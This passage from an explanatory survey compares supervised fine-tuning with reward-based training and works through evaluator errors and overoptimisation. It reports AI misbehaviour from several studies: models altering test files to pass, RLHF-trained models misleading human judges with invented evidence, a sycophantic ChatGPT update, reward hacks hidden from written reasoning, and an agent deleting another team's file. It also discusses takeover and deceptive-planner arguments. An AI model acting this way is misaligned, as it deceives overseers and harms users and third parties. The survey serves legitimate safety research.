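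|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Less forgetting | More forgetting (SFT) |
| Right and wrong answers | Less forgetting (GRPO) | More forgetting |

The source of the text made the difference. The method in the top left cell, which amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's current answers are correct, behaved much like GRPO. This shows that a developer can use an evaluator's choices through an SFT loss, though the method still needs an evaluator to pick out the correct answers.

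*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also examines the role of data, in a study of models that handle images and text. It tries to close the generalisation gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. Reinforcement learning already does some filtering, since prompts that the model always or never gets right have little effect on training. SFT and reinforcement learning can therefore start with the same prompts but learn from different ones. The paper also cites earlier results in which relatively small models reasoned better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after reinforcement learning.

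### A task that demonstrations nearly solved

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked what reinforcement learning adds once a model has good demonstrations. The model's task was to diagnose failed training runs of AI models. Each prompt contained a faulty configuration and extracts from the run's logs. The model had to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program gave partial credit for each part, up to a total of 1.

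The researchers had planned to compare the two methods by starting both from the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In a pilot, one pass through 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on difficult tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 updates of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. They therefore changed their research question and wrote down their new hypotheses and tests before the main run. The shifted tasks in the table use wording and variants of the faults that were absent from training.

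| Training | Difficult tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 updates of GRPO | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT, two passes | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then 60 updates of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The main test covered the two types of task where Sagtani and Garg expected reinforcement learning to help most. On a 100-point scale, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points on the difficult tasks (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51), which is compatible with no effect, and 0.33 points on the shifted tasks (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). The interval for the shifted tasks only just excludes zero, and it doesn't account for variation between training runs because the result comes from a single run.

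The SFT model could still have gained about 17 points on the difficult tasks, but the researchers suggest that its remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to correct. On 95 of the 160 difficult tasks it hadn't fully solved, the model got exactly the same score in three separate attempts, and identical scores give GRPO nothing to learn from. If so, reinforcement learning should help more on tasks that a model only sometimes gets right, but the study didn't test this.

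The study also used very little reinforcement learning. It ran 60 updates, each with 16 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 7,680 answers, while DeepSeek used about 5.3 million to train R1-Zero. Computing for the whole study cost $8.69. A longer run could have given a different result, especially from the base model, whose scores had begun to rise.

The study's task removed two of the usual reasons for using an evaluator. The program that generated the problems also generated perfect answers, so demonstrations took no extra work. The grader calculated those same answers, so evaluating was no easier than demonstrating. Reinforcement learning might be a better use of the budget where experts have to write each diagnosis by hand but a quick test can show whether the repaired run works. On the shifted tasks, SFT alone supplied 51.5 of the 51.8 points that the full procedure gained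 over the base model. This is good evidence that a developer with plenty of excellent demonstrations should use them first, and should then compare any model trained with reinforcement learning against the SFT model.

The results conflict less with those of Chu and colleagues than they seem to. The 1,200 demonstrations covered 30 types of problem, whereas each of Chu and colleagues' tasks had one fixed rule. The shift was also milder, because the new wording didn't make any previously correct answer wrong.

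### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations can also supply the score, because inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from them for a policy to train on. Ho and Ermon introduced a well-known variant in 2016 that works like Christiano's video game example, with a classifier called a discriminator that rewards the policy when it classifies the policy's behavior as the expert's. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy improves, so the reward changes throughout training.

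If $\rho(z)$ is the probability that a human answer has some feature $z$, and $\pi(z)$ is the probability that the model's answer has it, the best possible discriminator gives the answer a score of

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}.$$

Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and model answers. People repair a faulty program with a small edit 90% of the time and a complete rewrite 10% of the time, while the model makes small edits 20% of the time and rewrites 80% of the time. The discriminator scores a small edit at $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$ and a rewrite at $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, so training favours small edits. When the model's proportions match people's, every answer scores 0.5 and training favours neither kind of repair.

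This method trains the model on its own text, which removes exposure bias, and it needs no human comparisons. Like SFT, it only trains the model to match the demonstrators, not to exceed them. Recent work, such as RARO (Cai and Provilkov, 2025), applies it to language models when no program can check the answers. RARO trains a reasoning model and a critic against each other using only demonstrations.

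### Combining demonstrations with a verifiable reward

VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), combines a discriminator with a program that checks the answer. If an answer fails the check, its reward is zero. If it passes, its reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it came from the demonstrations. The average reward is therefore the pass rate multiplied by the average estimate for correct answers, which measures how closely they resemble the demonstrations.

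In the repair example, suppose a model passes the tests 70% of the time, but mostly by rewriting the program. Its passing answers earn 0.25 on average, so its overall reward is 0.18. A model that passes 60% of the time with a human mix of edits and rewrites earns an overall reward of 0.30. The method therefore trades some accuracy for answers that look more like people's.

Damani and colleagues tested this on repairing Python programs, using 22,000 human corrections. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, while keeping its edits about as small as people's. Training with a verifiable reward alone also produced high accuracy, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite being instructed not to. Models trained with SFT or with the discriminator alone learned to make small edits but didn't become much more accurate. It is much harder to infer from demonstrations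 what makes an edit correct than how small it should be, since every demonstration shows the size of the edit.

The comparison on this task was somewhat unfair to SFT. The human corrections contained only the finished code, while the models trained with reinforcement learning could develop their own reasoning before writing code. SFT might have done better if the corrections had included written explanations.

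Another language model judged the short stories. VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdicts alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. SFT lowered the win rate. Its stories lost coherence and got stuck in repetitive loops, which the researchers attributed to small errors building up on text unlike the training data. This is some of the more direct evidence that exposure bias matters in long texts, although nobody measured the effect separately.

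A third task had a deliberately faulty check. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code, but it could also pass by altering the test file. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the demonstrations and cheated this way in one in ten of them. When the faulty check was the only reward, the trained model cheated in over 96% of its answers, with or without a KL penalty. VARL reduced this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

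The discriminator's formula shows how this can happen. If 96% of the model's answers cheat but only 10% of the demonstrations do, a cheating answer scores $0.10/1.06 \approx 0.09$ and an honest one $0.90/0.94 \approx 0.96$. The KL penalty worked less well because it adds up differences in token probabilities, and the total may be small because a cheating answer can reuse most of an honest one's wording.

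The discriminator can also learn the wrong feature. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories then fluctuated during training. Christiano had foreseen this kind of problem with his example of a player who collects stars. Damani and colleagues avoided it by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. Somebody then has to decide which features matter, which brings back part of the work of defining a good answer. VARL also needs a working check and many demonstrations (15,000 to 25,000 in these experiments), so it improves the result without lowering the cost of the human data.

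## What goes wrong when the evaluator is mistaken

Training with an evaluator makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad answers that the evaluator overrates, even if they were rare at first. SFT, by contrast, reproduces a demonstrator's mistake about as often as it occurs in the demonstrations.

### Copying an error and searching for one

Suppose 1% of the demonstrations for a legal assistant cite a court case that doesn't exist. A model that copies them accurately will cite invented cases in about 1% of its answers.

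Now suppose the developer adds an evaluator that can't look up cases. Answers that cite invented cases get higher scores than any honest answer, because the invented cases fit the argument perfectly. Best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, will then pick an answer with invented cases whenever the $n$ answers include at least one. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^n$.

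Suppose the real quality of honest answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator gives each one a score equal to its real quality. An answer with an invented case has a real quality of −3, but the evaluator gives it a score of 5.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a bad one | Average score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
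| 4 | 3.9% | 1.19 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 3.60 | −0.19 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 4.83 | −2.56 |

Quality peaks at about 11 answers and then falls sharply, while the evaluator's score keeps rising. Testing the evaluator on the SFT model's answers would do little to reveal this problem, because the evaluator would prefer the better of two random answers 98% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also make rare bad answers common when the evaluator wrongly prefers them. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. Suppose 1% of answers are bad at first, and the evaluator scores every bad answer 1 and every honest answer 0. The share of bad answers then rises to 6.9% when $\beta$ is 0.5, to 60% when it is 0.2 and to 99.6% when it is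 0.1.

### How often evaluators are wrong

Real evaluators are much less accurate than the one in this example. The labelers Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they weren't trained on 69.6% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and all errors are independent, each labeler was right about 84% of the time and the reward models about 79%. These figures probably understate the accuracy of both, since some comparisons are a matter of taste.

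Agreement among labelers doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a shared preference for confident answers does not, and the reward model learns it as part of what makes an answer good. A second group of labelers, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the first group did. They may have been better judges, or they may have relied on the same superficial features.

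The standard that labelers apply can also be wrong. InstructGPT's labelers hadn't written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The reward model was therefore trained on a different standard from the one used to test the finished model. For a time, labelers also judged whether answers were potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

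### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means raising the evaluator's score past the point where real quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised policies for a proxy's score and measured the results with the gold model.

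The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gold scores closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

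Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in true quality to distribution shift, since optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the reward model was accurate. Random noise in the reward model's score can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real, so quality should keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

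More comparisons helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it. A larger policy didn't make overoptimisation worse. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the reward model than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

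*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and provides no information about the rest, so the most a policy can do is pick the best of the covered answers that suit the prompt. If a fraction $p$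 of all answers suit a given prompt, and the policy stays within a divergence $K$ of the original, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If 1% of answers suit the prompt, the model can gain up to 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons and up to 3.9 with 100,000, so ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 20%. With 10,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once the divergence from the original model reaches about 5.3, and moving further only risks overoptimisation.

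They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The result held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, with a slightly worse fit.

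Judgments may take less time than demonstrations, but these findings show that each new judgment adds less than the last, and that a developer can't fully make up for a weak reward model by optimising harder. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that labelers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Their experiments couldn't measure this error because they treated the gold model as correct by definition.

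### When people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers used PPO to further train SFT models with about 7 billion parameters. They then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge answers from before and after this training.

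Two reward models scored answers to the questions. One imitated careful judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the reward for programs imitated the way people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

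The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people approved the model's output, and how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

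The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training with the specialised reward model, people's verdicts on the questions were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the evaluator's tests caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but not in the trained model's, which passed 26.8%. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer.

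The time limits made these errors easier to miss. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people couldn't read in full in that time. More time would probably have reduced the errors, although Wen and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute on an answer. Their results apply to hurried judges and fairly small models.

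A further test showed that the rewards were the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

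OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why a model update made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users also sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

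A modest change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on user ratings. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer leads by $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points. If it counts for only 60%, the honest answer trails by 0.2, and training favours flattery. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the weights.)

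OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The trial and the new reward both depended on users' approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with the reward. OpenAI then added tests for flattery and committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

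Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, Google put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and the share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Staying close to the original model

Developers usually guard against overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues included for this purpose. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy moved less far from the original model, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty helps only when developers set it to stop the policy near the peak gold score,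 and finding that peak requires a better measure of quality than the reward model.

The penalty can also fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose there is a worthless answer that the SFT model gives with a probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by 10. The divergence is only about

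$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02,$$

so the penalty hardly matters, and users get no benefit from the higher score.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in real quality, despite the KL penalty. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, optimising under the penalty improves quality. For example, if errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, an error of 10,000 has a probability of around $e^{-50{,}000{,}000}$, and producing one in every thousand answers would require a KL divergence of about 50,000. Limiting scores to a fixed range also prevents this failure. If scores run from 0 to 1, changing one answer in a thousand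 can raise the average by at most 0.001.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors on the answers that optimisation favours. In the legal example, almost half of the answers chosen by best-of-64 selection cite invented cases. Labelers who looked up the cases would soon discover this, and a reward model trained on their judgments would stop favouring such answers.

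Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score increases by

$$\beta d \log k.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 8$, four rounds would add 2.8 points more than one round. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. The formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because it would predict unlimited gains.

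Fresh comparisons correct errors that labelers can recognise. In the study by Wen and colleagues, however, evaluators saw the trained model's own answers and still approved most of the wrong ones on the question-answering task. More judgments from the same hurried evaluators would have taught the reward model that those wrong answers were good.

### Programs as checkers

Confident prose doesn't affect the result of running tests, but a model can still exploit gaps in the tests. The two easy tests in the study by Wen and colleagues left such gaps. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem, which made it much harder for a wrong program to pass. Adding tests can remove many evaluation errors at once, and the same tests can be reused for any number of answers.

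Gaps can also lie outside the tests, as when the model trained by Damani and colleagues learned to alter the test file. When agents can delete files and change settings, checking only the final result may miss harm done along the way. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up disk space. A program that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks, even though it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

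In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce models that exploit faulty checks, though the comparison doesn't show which differences in training caused the gap.

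### Dividing the task

Some answers are too long for a person to check, so developers can divide the work into parts short enough to check. Wu and colleagues did this for book summaries. The labeler compares a summary of a passage with the passage, or a later summary with the shorter summaries it combines, and doesn't have to read the whole novel.

The model learned the lowest level first, and its summaries of passages were then used to judge its work at the next level. This is a simple form of iterated amplification, a proposal to train AI systems on hard tasks by combining their answers to easier ones. In the full proposal, the system also learns how to divide the task, but Wu and colleagues fixed the division in advance.

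A summary can be flawed even when each part passes its check. Suppose the summary of chapter 2 leaves out a locked drawer that seems unimportant, and in chapter 30 the drawer turns out to contain the murder weapon. The labeler for chapter 2 had no reason to object, and the labeler who checks the final summary never learns about the drawer. Small losses also accumulate across levels of summarizing. If each of three levels keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the final summary includes it only 73% of the time. The method works best when the parts can be judged separately, as with many passages of a novel, and less well when an error lies in how the parts fit together.

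### Critiques written by AI

A model can also point out possible errors for a person to confirm. Saunders and colleagues found that such critiques helped labellers find more flaws, including planted ones. Wen and colleagues note that most other research on helping evaluators hasn't included deliberately misleading errors. Those errors matter most here because optimisation tends to favour errors that evaluators miss.

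In the legal example, suppose critiques expose nine out of ten invented cases, so only 0.1% of answers are both bad and overrated. Best-of-64 selection then keeps a bad answer 6.2% of the time instead of 47.4%. But if the program draws about 640 answers, the rate returns to 47%. Making these answers ten times rarer lets the developer search through about ten times as many answers at the same risk, but doesn't make unlimited search safe.

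The critic may also have blind spots, particularly if it comes from the same model as the answer. Training then favours answers whose flaws neither the critic nor the person notices, which is a version of Wentworth's objection that people can't count the flaws nobody has shown them. Critiques are most useful when a flaw is easy to confirm once found, such as a citation to a court case that isn't in the records.

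### Whether imitation fails more safely

If optimisation searches for the evaluator's mistakes, training a system to copy people might be safer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that it is safer with respect to the most extreme danger, an AI system that takes control of the world and causes human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, so training an advanced imitator would push it away from this behaviour.

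Their claim is narrow, since an imitator could still give bad legal advice or help a criminal, as people do. The claim also depends on whom the model imitates. Many developers now use demonstrations written by other models, some of which were trained with reinforcement learning. The fact that no person has taken over the world is little evidence of what a model that imitates one of them would do.

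Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that training a model to copy human decisions could make it dangerous. People plan, so a model that predicts their decisions well may learn to plan too, but probably not in exactly the same way. For example, a person might consider only the next few years, while the model learns to plan with no time limit. Such a planner may have reasons to gather resources and avoid interference, whatever its final goal.

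Cohen and Hutter treat this as a claim that optimal planning is simpler to learn than human planning. They reply that people never plan optimally in the relevant sense. Even a writer who spends hours on a single paragraph doesn't first take over the world to make sure of finishing it. A model smart enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish the two kinds of planning, and its training rewards it for doing so. A model that acted like a person in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few would also be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data.

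This answers the extreme case well, but Krueger's example is subtler. Someone who plans a year ahead and someone who plans a century ahead will make the same choice in most everyday situations, and the SFT loss can distinguish them only where their choices differ. Large datasets probably contain many such cases, which supports Cohen and Hutter, but a model with new powers may face decisions that no demonstrator ever faced. They disagree about whether human data constrains the model's planning well enough in those situations. Krueger was also unsure how serious the problem was, and acknowledged that small errors in copying a person might be harmless.

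A related worry is that an imitator might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people during training only to avoid being changed. Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They reply that during training such a planner would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that predicts human behaviour, so training should replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They are less confident in this reply than in their main argument because the reply depends on the network's design.

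Experiments with current models are less reassuring about ordinary failures. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers finetuned a model on examples of cheating that caused only minor harm, and its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In another test, the examples involved no oversight, yet the model's rate of cheating on tasks where this required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. SFT may thus reproduce an error at its original rate on familiar prompts and still make similar errors more likely in more serious situations. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure. The training set also consisted entirely of cheating, so the result doesn't show what would happen if 1% of demonstrations were bad.

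### What safer imitation gives up

The main practical objection to pure imitation is that it gives up too much capability. Cohen and Hutter describe reinforcement learning agents as trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and developers usually want competence. Pure imitation would rule out gains like those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning alone. A company that stopped at SFT would probably lose customers to one that also used reinforcement learning, so the safety argument might persuade regulators more easily than developers.

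A developer can compromise by sampling a small number $n$ of answers from the SFT model and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. This best-of-$n$ selection makes any answer at most $n$ times as probable as it was before. With $n = 16$, a dangerous answer that had a one-in-a-million probability stays below 16 in a million, even if the evaluator gives it the highest possible score. If quality is normally distributed and the evaluator is accurate, the selected answer is still about 1.8 standard deviations better on average than a single sample.

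This selection takes 16 times as much computing for every answer. To avoid this, the developer could finetune the model on the selected answers, so that it produces them directly, and then repeat the process. But each round can multiply an answer's probability by up to 16 again. Five rounds could multiply it by as much as $16^5$, or about a million, and the dangerous answer could become the model's usual response. Every round would be SFT on the model's own best-scoring answers, but repeated selection would favor answers that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly, just as reinforcement learning does.
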